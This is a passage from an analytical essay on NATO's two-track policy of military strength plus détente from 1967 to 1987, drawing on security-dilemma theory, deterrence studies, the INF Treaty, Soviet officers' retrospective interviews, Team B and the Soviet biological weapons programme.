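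In the safest world, defending is easier than attacking and offensive forces look different from defensive ones, so a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and others can identify an aggressor by the forces it builds. Jervis thinks most periods of history fall between the safest and most dangerous worlds, with defence having the advantage but observers unable to easily tell offensive and defensive forces apart. States can then often find compatible policies, provided they are roughly equal in power and do not demand too much security.

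His nuclear example shows how much the choice of weapon can matter. Land-based missiles could retaliate against cities, but they could also destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so each new one made the rival less secure. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate for many military targets and were not the main means of attacking other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without the other having to respond.

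Jervis then considers two objections to his example. One is that a build-up of submarine missiles will also cause alarm if leaders or third countries believe that a larger arsenal brings political influence. The other is that a side with more missiles could fight a limited nuclear war of attrition. He answers that both depend heavily on what leaders believe, and that American policy and statements could change those beliefs. So whether strength spoils détente depends partly on what governments say about their weapons.

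One track can also interfere with the other through the rival's domestic politics. Glaser argues that a defender's policy can shift the balance between moderates and hardliners, even if no individual changes his mind. Moderates may argue that the defender armed only because their own government had armed first, but Glaser thinks they probably cannot sustain this argument unless the defender soon reciprocates their restraint. A government that maintains its strength while its talks produce nothing may therefore weaken the moderates it most needs. It would take evidence from both American chip export controls and talks with China to show whether the controls affect the talks in this way.

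### How gestures can reveal the rival's type

A government can stop hedging if it learns enough to push its estimate below 1/4 or above 5/6, where a single track does better in the table. Learning that much is difficult because an expansionist rival has a strong incentive to talk like a security-seeking one.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) uses game theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* to study how states can get past this through costly signals, which are gestures that a state would find too expensive or risky to make if it were lying. An expansionist state would happily make a tiny unilateral troop withdrawal to lull the other side, but even a state that sincerely wants peace would not dare make a huge one, because the other side might attack. A useful gesture falls between these, at a size that a trustworthy state would risk and an untrustworthy one would not.

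Kydd's central result is that such a size exists if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition is often plausible, because a security-seeking state values mutual restraint highly, while an expansionist one would be giving up forces it hoped to use. But the condition may fail when a security-seeking state is so frightened that even a modest risk seems intolerable.

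In a two-track policy, military strength lets a government make larger gestures without risking disaster. It also makes each gesture less informative, because a rival can see that a very strong state gives up little by withdrawing a few divisions. Evan Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) argues that scholars who expect states to reveal their motives by changing their military posture have given an incomplete account of the constraints those states face.

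States can limit the risk by proceeding in small steps. Jervis, borrowing from the economist Thomas Schelling, notes that when states break a large bargain into a series of small ones, each can see whether the other has kept its word, and a single betrayal does little damage. Inspections also help by giving early warning. NATO's second track could in principle have worked as a series of small bargains, although the ministers wrote no steps into the text.

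Some of the evidence for costly signals comes from a laboratory experiment in which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, had people play a version of Kydd's model. They found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted, but had a reservation about how often the players cooperated. The players did not risk invasion, so the experiment tests whether the reasoning makes sense to people more than whether governments follow it.

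Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that states which come to see another as hostile can respond in many ways, such as arming, finding new allies or striking first. In a model that allows for these reactions, even diplomatic statements that require no sacrifice can change what an adversary believes about intentions. So the talks in a two-track policy may give a government some information before either side has made a concession.

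### Evidence from deterrence crises

The best-known statistical evidence on mixing firmness with flexibility comes from the political scientist Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), which examined 58 historical cases of "extended immediate deterrence". Deterrence is "extended" when a state tries to protect another state, as the United States protected Western Europe, and "immediate" when a threat has already been made. James Fearon used the same cases in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994). He reports that Huth and his colleague Bruce Russett listed cases since 1885 in which a challenger threatened a smaller "protégé" state and a defender replied with a threat of its own.

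Huth and Russett counted the defender as successful in 34 of the 58 cases, or almost 60 per cent. Huth then used probit analysis to estimate how different factors changed the probability that deterrence held. Defenders did better when they had the forces to deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. They also did better when they reciprocated in both diplomacy and military moves, resisting pressure and answering moderation with moderation.

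Huth's third finding closely fits Jervis's two errors. Deterrence was more likely to fail if, in a past confrontation with the same challenger, the defender had either backed down under pressure or refused to compromise. The deterrence model would predict the first result, and the spiral model the second.

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) recounts how Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, two political scientists who doubted that deterrent threats often work, rejected most of the case list. They accepted only 10 cases as real deterrence encounters and found at most two successes among them. They argued that the rejected cases had too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to fight. Troop movements can serve many purposes, so Lebow and Stein wanted documents and historical context before inferring either side's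 intentions.

If the challenger never planned to attack, as Lebow and Stein complained of some cases, the defender deterred nothing, and counting the case as a success makes the defender's policy look more effective than it was. Huth and Russett agreed that intentions mattered, but replied that they had used observable signs, such as statements and mobilisations, because a researcher who already knows how a crisis ended can too easily read the intentions back into it. They noted that Lebow and Stein had offered no consistent rules of their own. They also pointed out that the one robust success Lebow and Stein recognised, an American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, did not fit the definition because it was a threat to suspend economic aid.

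Fearon thinks both sides missed that states choose which crises to enter. A challenger that expects strong resistance will usually stay out, so those that go ahead anyway tend to be unusually determined, and even a believable threat is unlikely to stop them. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela over debts, expecting little American resistance. Theodore Roosevelt sent a large naval force to the Caribbean, and Germany agreed to arbitration, although the Americans had given no very convincing sign that they would go to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor already thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia. When Russia mobilised, the Germans believed the threat but went to war anyway.

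Lebow and Stein discarded the cases with weak threats and kept mostly the hard ones, so their low success rate is weak evidence of how well deterrence works in general. Huth's results have a related problem, because defenders may find it easier to be flexible with challengers who were never very determined. Flexibility would then accompany success without causing much of it.

Huth's study is still moderately good evidence that a defender can be both firm and flexible without making its own threats ineffective, which the hedge depends on. But all 58 cases begin after a challenger has made a threat. NATO in 1967 was trying to prevent such threats over many years, which scholars call general deterrence, and Fearon shows that factors that help general deterrence can look harmful in a sample of crises. Researchers also can't simply count the years without a Soviet attack as successes, because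 Moscow may never have planned one.

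## How did NATO's two tracks work from 1968 to 1987?

Events strained one track or the other several times between 1968 and 1987, beginning eight months after the ministers approved the Harmel Report.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In June 1968, at Reykjavik, the allies made the arms control offer that the Harmel Report had lacked. In NATO's *Mutual And Balanced Force Reductions* (1968), every member except France called on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to join in seeking force cuts on both sides. The cuts had to be reciprocal, balanced in scope and timing, and consistent with the vital security interests "of all parties", which included the Soviet Union. NATO tied this offer to the strength track by refusing to reduce its overall military capability except as part of mutual reductions. It reasoned that one-sided cuts would weaken both its security and the prospects for a deal.

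The allies were already departing from this rule. The historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the period using archives from both alliances, writes in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?* (2005) that flexible response had prepared the way for cuts in American forces in Europe and in European defence budgets, and that some reductions had begun. Time's *NATO* quotes Brosio recalling that hopes for détente at Reykjavik had tended to "put in doubt the very necessity of a common alliance".

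On the night of 20 August 1968, the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop the reforms of its Communist leader, Alexander Dubček. Most Western experts had expected Moscow not to use force.

NATO responded on both tracks. It stayed vigilant without calling a general alert, and it cancelled current and planned cuts to its conventional forces. According to NATO's communiqué, in November the ministers approved more manpower, better equipment and faster mobilisation of reserves. They also reported that they had reduced the level and scope of their contacts with the five invading states. Prospects for force reductions had suffered a severe setback, but the allies would keep preparing for talks until the atmosphere improved. Good relations between East and West remained their political goal.

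The pause was short. In April 1969 the ministers told NATO's council to list the issues most suitable for negotiation with the East, according to the communiqué reprinted in Hansard (1969). Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia. One British MP asked why NATO had not pressed on with troop reductions. Another, Jock Bruce-Gardyne, noted that the Foreign Secretary had reportedly seen scope for negotiation if the Russians confined their aggressive instincts to their own alliance. He asked whether the government now subscribed to the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet Union's claimed right to intervene in other socialist countries.

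Bruce-Gardyne had a point, because the two-track policy protected NATO's members but did nothing for the Czechs. *The Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia and Détente* is harsher, arguing that the occupation exposed the détente of the preceding years as an illusion. That criticism is fair when applied to the hopes Brosio described, but less fair to the Harmel Report, in which the ministers had written that the basic problems with Moscow remained. Mastny judges NATO's response "on the whole calm, reasonable, and ultimately effective".

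The invasion also did not settle which kind of rival NATO faced, because a government that crushes reform inside its own bloc may be preparing to expand or may be afraid of losing what it has. The allies did not need to decide which was true. They strengthened their defences and reduced their contacts for a few months, then resumed the search for talks without needing a new policy.

### From the Eastern treaties to Helsinki, 1969–75

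Willy Brandt became West German chancellor in October 1969 and soon achieved détente's first major results. In the Moscow Treaty of August 1970, West Germany and the Soviet Union renounced force and promised to respect Europe's existing borders. A treaty with Poland followed in December. In 1972 West Germany signed a treaty with East Germany that accepted it as a state, though not as a foreign country, and in 1973 it signed one with Czechoslovakia. West Germany gave up very little in practice, because it had no means of recovering the lost eastern territories, and it kept open the legal possibility of German unity.

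The commentary in the Berlin Policy Journal argues that these steps would have been impossible without NATO's strength and solidarity. This is plausible, since a West German government without American protection would have had much more to fear from a bargain with Moscow. But that protection had existed since the 1950s without producing such treaties, so their timing is better explained by Brandt's election.

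Berlin mattered most to the other Western powers. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the communists could obstruct the roads and railways to it. The Soviet Union wanted a conference on European security that would confirm the borders of 1945. NATO would not agree to the conference without progress on Berlin. A document circulated by NATO (1970) records a complaint by the Soviet news agency TASS that the allies were creating "artificial obstacles".

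The condition led to an agreement on Berlin, which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. In it, Moscow guaranteed civilian traffic to the western sectors. That December NATO announced that its ministers would begin exploring a conference once the Berlin arrangements were legally complete. Moscow had set its own condition and would not bring the Berlin agreement into force until the West German parliament had approved the Moscow Treaty. The agreement and the treaty both took effect in June 1972.

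The Western governments then also secured Soviet participation in the force-reduction talks first offered at Reykjavik by agreeing to attend the conference in exchange, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*. In these years, governments mostly traded one negotiation for another. They did not offer to cut NATO's existing armies in return for progress on Berlin, or threaten to build new weapons if the talks failed.

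Keeping those armies in place was difficult because many American senators wanted to bring troops home from Europe, where the United States had about 285,000 in 1970, according to Time. That December, President Richard Nixon pledged to maintain and improve American forces there, and not to reduce them except as part of reciprocal cuts with the East. The pledge depended on "a similar approach by the other Allies" (NATO, 1970), and the European governments had just promised a programme of extra defence improvements. In May 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed withdrawing 150,000 troops, but the Senate rejected his amendment by 61 votes to 36 after heavy lobbying by the administration. Five days before the vote, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had publicly shown interest in force-reduction talks, which helped Nixon's officials argue that the United States should not withdraw troops unilaterally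 when it might soon be able to trade those cuts for Soviet ones.

The prospect of mutual cuts helped protect NATO's forces from cuts at home, which is fairly good evidence that strength can depend on détente, as well as the reverse.

The superpowers' own Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, known as SALT I. The first was a treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles. It left each side vulnerable to the other's retaliation, which reduced the incentive to build ever more missiles to overcome a defensive shield. The second froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, but it allowed each side to put several warheads on each missile, and both did. Mastny blames Washington for this because it refused even to stop testing multiple warheads. Washington argued that Moscow would otherwise have too little incentive to negotiate,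 which Mastny calls "spurious grounds". He argues that the result was a temporary détente and a more lasting arms race within agreed limits.

The security conference ended with the Helsinki Final Act, which the leaders of 35 states signed in August 1975. The Soviet Union obtained a declaration that Europe's frontiers were inviolable, although the text allowed governments to change them peacefully and by agreement. The signatories also promised to give notice of large military manoeuvres and to respect human rights. None of this was legally binding, but dissidents in the East could now cite the promises their governments had signed, as the founders of Charter 77 did in Czechoslovakia less than eighteen months later.

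In NATO's *Washington Statement on East-West relations* (1984), the foreign ministers credited the Harmel Report's policy with the Berlin agreement, better relations between the two German states, SALT I and the Helsinki Final Act, calling them "the fruits of this policy". Writing for the Atlantic Council, Shea makes a similar case, but he acknowledges that the report was not the only cause or always the dominant one, and mentions Brandt and Nixon. He also makes the more modest claim that the report made NATO the place where the allies coordinated their separate efforts. That seems about right, because the allies could not have held to the Berlin condition if one of them had gone to the conference early.

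### The force talks that produced nothing

The talks most directly descended from the Harmel Report were the least successful. They opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended on 2 February 1989 without any agreement, as the British government told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1989).

Geography and troop numbers both made it hard to agree on reductions. American troops who left Germany would go home across an ocean, whereas Soviet troops could withdraw a few hundred miles and return by road. The Warsaw Pact also had more soldiers in the area, so equal cuts would have preserved its advantage, and equal ceilings would have required it to cut more troops than NATO. NATO had insisted in 1970 that reductions should not put either side at a military disadvantage "having regard for the differences arising from geographical and other considerations" (Hansard, 1970). The two sides then argued for years about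 how many Eastern troops there were.

Jonathan Dean, who had led the American delegation in Vienna, argues in *MBFR* that NATO made "a classic arms control mistake" in trying to solve its military problems through larger Warsaw Pact reductions. He adds that successive US administrations regarded the talks as mainly a European concern. American officials blamed the Warsaw Pact. In December 1985 NATO accepted the East's framework for a limited first agreement, in which the superpowers would make initial cuts and all participants would then promise not to increase their forces. A White House statement complained that the Warsaw Pact had still shown no inclination to respond constructively (Reagan Library, 1986).

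The British government thought the talks had at least improved understanding of a complicated subject. Shea goes further and says that their findings formed the basis of the 1990 treaty limiting tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons in Europe. But the talks lasted sixteen years without producing an agreement of their own. Perhaps their most useful result came before they began, when the prospect of them helped to defeat Mansfield, although it would be strange to call that détente.

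### The SS-20 and Afghanistan

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear weapons. It then began replacing its older missiles aimed at Europe with the SS-20. The U.S. Department of Defense's *INF Treaty* describes the SS-20 as mobile, accurate, and able to hide and redeploy quickly. It carried three warheads to its predecessors' one. Its range of 5,000 kilometres let it reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory, but not most of the United States.

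The SS-20 broke no agreement, because SALT I covered only longer-range weapons, but it exposed a weakness in flexible response. NATO had no land-based missiles in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union, so an American president might once again have to risk American cities to answer an attack on European cities. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt raised the problem in a speech in London in October 1977. He argued that equality between the superpowers' long-range arsenals made imbalances within Europe more dangerous.

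The allies responded first on the strength track. In 1977 they set a target of raising defence spending by about 3 per cent a year after inflation, though several missed it. Détente meanwhile continued, and in June 1979 Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II.

Carter's policy changed after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. He asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union and organised a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Ronald Reagan, who succeeded him in January 1981, had campaigned against détente. He sharply increased military spending and pressed the Europeans to join technology embargoes. The West European governments also condemned the invasion, but they had more to lose from the end of détente. West Germans could now visit relatives in the East, and several countries were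 planning to buy more Soviet gas.

The Harmel Report set no test for failure, so the allies had no way to resolve this disagreement, and each side could cite real events that supported its view of détente. An American hawk could point to the SS-20 and Afghanistan as proof that Moscow had used détente as cover for expansion. Even the allies collectively complained in their 1984 statement that their restraint "has not been met with reciprocal restraint by the Soviets". A European defender of détente could answer that Afghanistan was outside the area the policy covered and that Berlin was quiet.

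The American criticism was stronger on missiles than on Afghanistan. NATO had not modernised its medium-range forces while the Soviet Union modernised its own, so for several years the two-track policy had been weaker militarily than the Harmel Report intended. This was as much a failure to maintain strength as a failure of détente.

### The 1979 missile decision

NATO had already acted on the SS-20 when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. On 12 December 1979, foreign and defence ministers of every ally except France approved the deployment in Europe of 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, 572 in all, each with a single warhead. In the same decision (NATO, 1979), they supported an American offer to negotiate equal and verifiable limits on such missiles. They also agreed to remove 1,000 older American warheads from Europe, so the total there would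 fall despite the new missiles.

The ministers cited the Harmel Report, and many writers since have treated the 1979 decision as an application of it. The two policies are similar, but NATO sought different things from Moscow under each. Under the 1967 formula, NATO maintained its existing forces whatever Moscow did, set no deadline and did not offer to trade its strength away. In 1979 NATO announced specific new weapons, due to arrive from December 1983, and told Moscow that the number might change if the Soviet Union accepted limits on its own weapons.

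Schelling distinguished deterring a rival, which succeeds if the rival does nothing, from compelling it to change course, which is harder because the rival has to back down in public. The missile decision was meant to do both. The Pershings and cruise missiles would deter an attack once they were in place, and until then the prospect of their deployment was supposed to make Moscow give up missiles it had already deployed.

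NATO's ministers committed themselves to deploying the new missiles because they thought deployment was necessary for deterrence and as a foundation for serious talks. They promised only to re-examine NATO's needs "in the light of concrete results", though popular accounts often say they promised to deploy only if the talks failed. The all-or-nothing offer came from Reagan in November 1981. Under his "zero option", the United States would cancel all its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older equivalents.

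A conditional threat has one clear advantage over the Harmel formula because it includes a test, in this case whether the SS-20s would be removed. Its disadvantage is the deadline, when the side that made the threat must either carry it out and perhaps lose the talks, or back down and lose credibility.

The Soviet Union at first refused to talk unless NATO revoked its decision. It relented in July 1980, and preliminary discussions began in Geneva that autumn. The Soviets wanted to limit each side to 300 missiles and aircraft, count British and French weapons in the Western total, and bar new American missiles. The United States insisted on equality between the superpowers alone.

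Meanwhile, millions of West Europeans came to oppose the missiles. By 1983 about five million people had signed the Krefeld Appeal, which called on the West German government to withdraw its support for the missiles. In October that year, several hundred thousand people demonstrated in Bonn and about half a million in The Hague. The governments kept supporting deployment, and the West German parliament approved it on 22 November. The next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks. Some Soviet leaders may have feared an American attack that year.

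The offer to negotiate probably helped the governments survive this opposition, since they could tell voters that Moscow had left the talks. It did not win over the peace movement or remove every difficulty. According to treaty data in Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the United States had deployed 309 of the 464 cruise missiles by November 1987, but none of those intended for the Netherlands, where the government had put off its decision for years.

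The allies continued to pursue détente after the walkout. Two weeks later, their foreign ministers rejected "any spirit of confrontation", said they would welcome any serious proposal and announced that they had ordered a review of East–West relations, according to NATO (1983). The review, which the Belgian foreign minister, Leo Tindemans, had suggested, ended in the Washington statement of May 1984, in which the allies reaffirmed the Harmel Report and wrote that "military strength alone cannot guarantee a peaceful future". Meanwhile, missiles continued to arrive in West Germany, Britain and Italy.

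No negotiations on these missiles took place in 1984. The strength track had stopped the most important part of the détente track for sixteen months. This kind of interference can ruin a hedge, but here the damage was temporary. In January 1985 the two governments agreed to new talks, which opened in March, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

Gorbachev and Reagan came close to an agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986, but Gorbachev tied it to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and in July he agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles and a class of shorter-range ones worldwide. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, almost exactly eight years after NATO's decision and twenty after the Harmel Report.

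By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the totals by type:

| Side | Missiles destroyed | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1,846 | 718 SS-12, 654 SS-20, 239 SS-23 |
| United States | 846 | 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing II, 169 Pershing IA |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States because it had more to begin with. Richter describes the principle as equal results rather than equal steps. NATO had sought equal results in Vienna for years without success. The treaty also let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases and watch the gates of its missile factories, but it did not require either side to dismantle the nuclear warheads. It lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise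 missile.

### Who or what deserves the credit?

Admirers of the 1979 missile decision make large claims for it. *NATO's double-track decision*, from the European Network Remembrance and Solidarity, which promotes the study of twentieth-century history, argues that Soviet leaders could neither give up their missiles nor compete with NATO technologically, so the decision "marked the beginning of the end" of Soviet superpower status. The argument from strength explains the INF Treaty fairly well. The Pershing II could reach important Soviet targets within minutes, so Moscow had reason to want it removed. Without the new missiles, the United States would have had few comparable weapons to trade for the SS-20. The final terms were also much closer to Reagan's zero option than to anything the Soviet Union had proposed in 1981.

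The timing does not fit this argument well. The missiles began arriving in late 1983, and Soviet leaders boycotted arms talks for more than a year in response. Big concessions came only under Gorbachev, who faced the same missiles as his predecessors but drew a different conclusion from them. Strength alone therefore did not produce the treaty, though it may have been necessary.

Those who credit engagement point to the contacts and habits of negotiation built up since 1969. West German payments, visits and trade gave the East Europeans a stake in good relations, and the Helsinki Final Act gave dissidents a text to cite. By 1985 both superpowers also had officials who had worked for years on the details of arms control. Mastny, by contrast, thinks superpower détente "gave the moribund Soviet system a lease on life" and prolonged the arms race. If he is right, the second track delayed the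 end of the Cold War. His objection is hard to dismiss, because Western credits and technology did help Eastern governments put off reform. But if the Soviet Union had collapsed in the 1970s, under leaders who had sent tanks into Prague, the collapse might have been far more violent.

Soviet economic decline explains why Moscow needed relief, and people inside the Warsaw Pact saw it coming. Mastny quotes the Czechoslovak chief of staff, Otakar Rytíř, telling his officers in March 1968 that they were arming in competition with a richer West and that "this competition, comrades, we cannot win". In a letter the next day, Rytíř imagined the West calculating that a small push would make the socialist states collapse without a shot. The collapse came about twenty years later. Rytíř's evidence also makes it harder to separate NATO's strength from Soviet economic decline as explanations, since the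 competition he feared was partly NATO's doing. Mastny thinks that NATO's improved conventional forces eventually helped convince Moscow that it could not win the technological race.

Soviet decline does not explain the form that change took. The economy was already in serious trouble under Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country between Brezhnev and Gorbachev, but neither made comparable concessions. A weakening state can also become more repressive or more reckless. Gorbachev went beyond what NATO demanded, and in 1988 began to cut Soviet forces without requiring American cuts in return. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media attributes this both to his commitment to reform and to an economy that could no longer sustain the armed forces. He also declined to use force when the East European regimes fell in 1989, the reverse of Brezhnev's decision in 1968.

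In the most convincing explanation, Gorbachev deserves the most credit for how the Cold War ended, and economic decline made it possible for a leader like him to win support for such changes. NATO's policy ranks third. It influenced the INF Treaty more than the revolutions of 1989, which NATO had not planned.

Third place is still a respectable result for a hedge, since the allies had to plan without knowing who would lead the Soviet Union next. Jervis warned that leaders cannot bind their successors, and NATO could not have known in 1983 that a very different Soviet leader would take power sixteen months later. If the allies had given up their missiles in the face of the protests, they would have had much less to offer Gorbachev in return for his. He would have had to persuade them to negotiate at all if they had given up on talks after the walkout.

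## How far did each side misread the other?

Western governments made both of Jervis's errors during the Cold War, sometimes in the same decade. They overestimated Soviet hostility in some matters and trusted Moscow too much in others. Soviet leaders also misread the West. The credit due to the two-track policy depends on how large these errors were and whether arms or talks made them less dangerous.

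### Soviet officers look back

John Hines, a former US Army officer, spent much of the 1980s analysing Soviet strategy for the American government. From 1990 he went to Moscow to ask the Soviets what they had been planning. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) compiled the answers for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. They interviewed 22 Soviets and seven Americans. The Soviets included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who ran the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of its strategy for a future war, and several managers from the missile industry.

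Most of the Soviet interviewees said they had expected the West to attack. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, reports that virtually all of them thought the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. Akhromeev insisted that the Soviet Union had never intended to use nuclear weapons first. In OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, another release of the interviews, he says that the side that struck first would have won militarily, but that in practice neither side would have won.

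Other evidence makes this believable. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study that found Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. At a 1972 exercise, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to press a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

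The Soviet plans for Europe were much more aggressive than these fears suggest. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, told Hines that the planners assumed NATO would attack first. Soviet forces would then counter-attack, advance 500 kilometres in five to seven days, and eventually reach the continent's western coast. By the mid-1980s the General Staff thought it could reach the English Channel without using nuclear weapons, while the SS-20s deterred NATO from using its own. A NATO officer who saw the forces this required had no way of knowing that the plan began with a Western attack. Batenin also implied that the SS-20 had made some Soviet officers more eager for war.

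Akhromeev's assurance about first use was also narrower than it sounds. Soviet officers distinguished starting a nuclear war from pre-emption, which meant striking an enemy that was about to launch. Batenin said that if the General Staff had seen NATO preparing a nuclear strike, it would have wanted to strike first. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Viktor Surikov, who had worked in missile research, described pre-emption as the basic Soviet posture. He said this was because well-informed leaders doubted their own systems could survive an attack and respond. Brezhnev renounced pre-emption in 1980, according to Burr and Savranskaya, but before then a frightened Soviet leadership could have started a nuclear war because it misread an alert.

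Hines found a technical mistake that made both sides more suspicious. American planners preferred to attack missile silos with nuclear explosions in the air, while Soviet planners relied on explosions at ground level, and each side seems to have assumed that the other calculated damage the way it did. By Soviet calculations, American silos were so vulnerable that the missiles in them made sense mainly for a first strike. The Americans failed to see how worried the Soviets were about their own silos. Soviet crews learned to launch faster so that they could get their missiles out before American warheads landed, but American analysts thought they were preparing to pre-empt.

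According to Hines, American analysts overestimated Soviet aggressiveness more often than they underestimated it, largely because they inferred intentions from the number of weapons, assuming that the generals had ordered what the factories produced. But under Brezhnev the defence industry often decided what to build, and it kept production lines open to protect its own interests. At one stage the Soviet Union was running twelve intercontinental missile programmes at once. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence.

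If Hines is right, neither deterrence nor détente had much effect on the size of the Soviet arsenal, because Soviet factories would have kept producing weapons whether the United States armed or held back. But Moscow usually copied American advances in weapons technology, including multiple warheads. That pattern strengthens Mastny's complaint that Washington should have been willing to stop testing those warheads before SALT I.

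Hines was not neutral, because he had argued inside the Pentagon that Moscow wanted to keep any European war free of nuclear weapons. He recalls with some bitterness that intelligence managers cut his briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to twelve minutes and removed its substance. His interviews supported his view, but he also reports evidence against the more trusting analysts, some of whom had believed that Moscow accepted nuclear parity when it was seeking superiority. He even thinks that growing Soviet power encouraged Moscow to expand its influence abroad, which gave the United States good reason to respond.

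Akhromeev's account is some of the best evidence for détente. He told Hines that he had deeply distrusted American intentions until he met his counterparts on the Joint Chiefs in 1988 and found them thoughtful and responsible. He concluded that each side had misread the other's intentions for years. By 1988, two decades after the Harmel Report, NATO's second track had produced plenty of contact between diplomats but apparently little between the officers who planned for war.

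### Team B

In the mid-1970s, many people in Washington worried that American intelligence was too trusting. In the 1960s the agencies had predicted fewer Soviet missiles than Moscow built, and they disagreed about what the build-up meant. In April 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed that independent experts study the secret evidence and write a rival estimate as an experiment.

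The experts studied Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the group on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledged that the members had a reputation for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. They believed that Moscow did not accept that nuclear war would be mutual suicide, and that it was seeking the superiority to fight and win one.

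In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Intelligence Committee found the idea of an outside review legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. But it thought the exercise was less useful than it might have been because Team B represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to decide whose estimate of the Soviet Union was correct.

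Later evidence gives Team B a mixed record. Hines's interviews confirm that Moscow wanted superiority and saw no contradiction between deterring a war and preparing to fight one, but they do not support the claim that it expected to win. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former official of the US arms control agency, examined some of Team B's forecasts in a 1993 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Team B had expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number. The team had also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one in secret, an argument that no evidence could refute.

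The CIA's regular analysts, whom Team B accused of complacency, were not much more accurate. In 1989 an internal review found that official estimates made between 1974 and 1986 had consistently exaggerated how fast Moscow would modernise its strategic forces.

Defenders of Team B argue that its criticism of method has held up better than its forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror-imaging, bureaucratic rivalry and the habit of assessing each Soviet weapon in isolation, and sees some of the same faults in American intelligence today. A CIA draft written soon after the exercise, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), considered whether to treat the report as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". That description seems fair for the criticism of method but generous for the conclusions about Soviet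 aims.

The two-track policy gave little protection against this error. SALT I had made Soviet launchers easier to count, because each side had promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. But Team B and the CIA were arguing about what the missiles were for, and counting them could not settle that. The strength track probably made matters worse, since officials who believed Moscow planned to win a nuclear war had reason to buy more weapons and distrust SALT II. Hines thinks the harm was limited in the 1970s because experienced officials such as defence secretaries James Schlesinger and Harold Brown looked at the data themselves and ignored bad analysis. He thinks some of their successors in the 1980s were less sceptical.

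### The secret biological weapons programme

Team B's critics can point to evidence that it exaggerated the Soviet threat. The strongest example of the West underestimating that threat is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union broke a major agreement for about twenty years, and Western governments did not know the extent of the violation.

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but had no inspection regime. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

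The Soviet Union signed, and within about two years it had created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organisation, to expand its weapons work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992. He told Congress in 1998 that about 60,000 people had worked on the whole programme, and that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. These figures come from one defector, and Moscow has never published a full account to check them against. But other defectors, visits by foreign experts and later Russian admissions leave no serious doubt that the programme was enormous.

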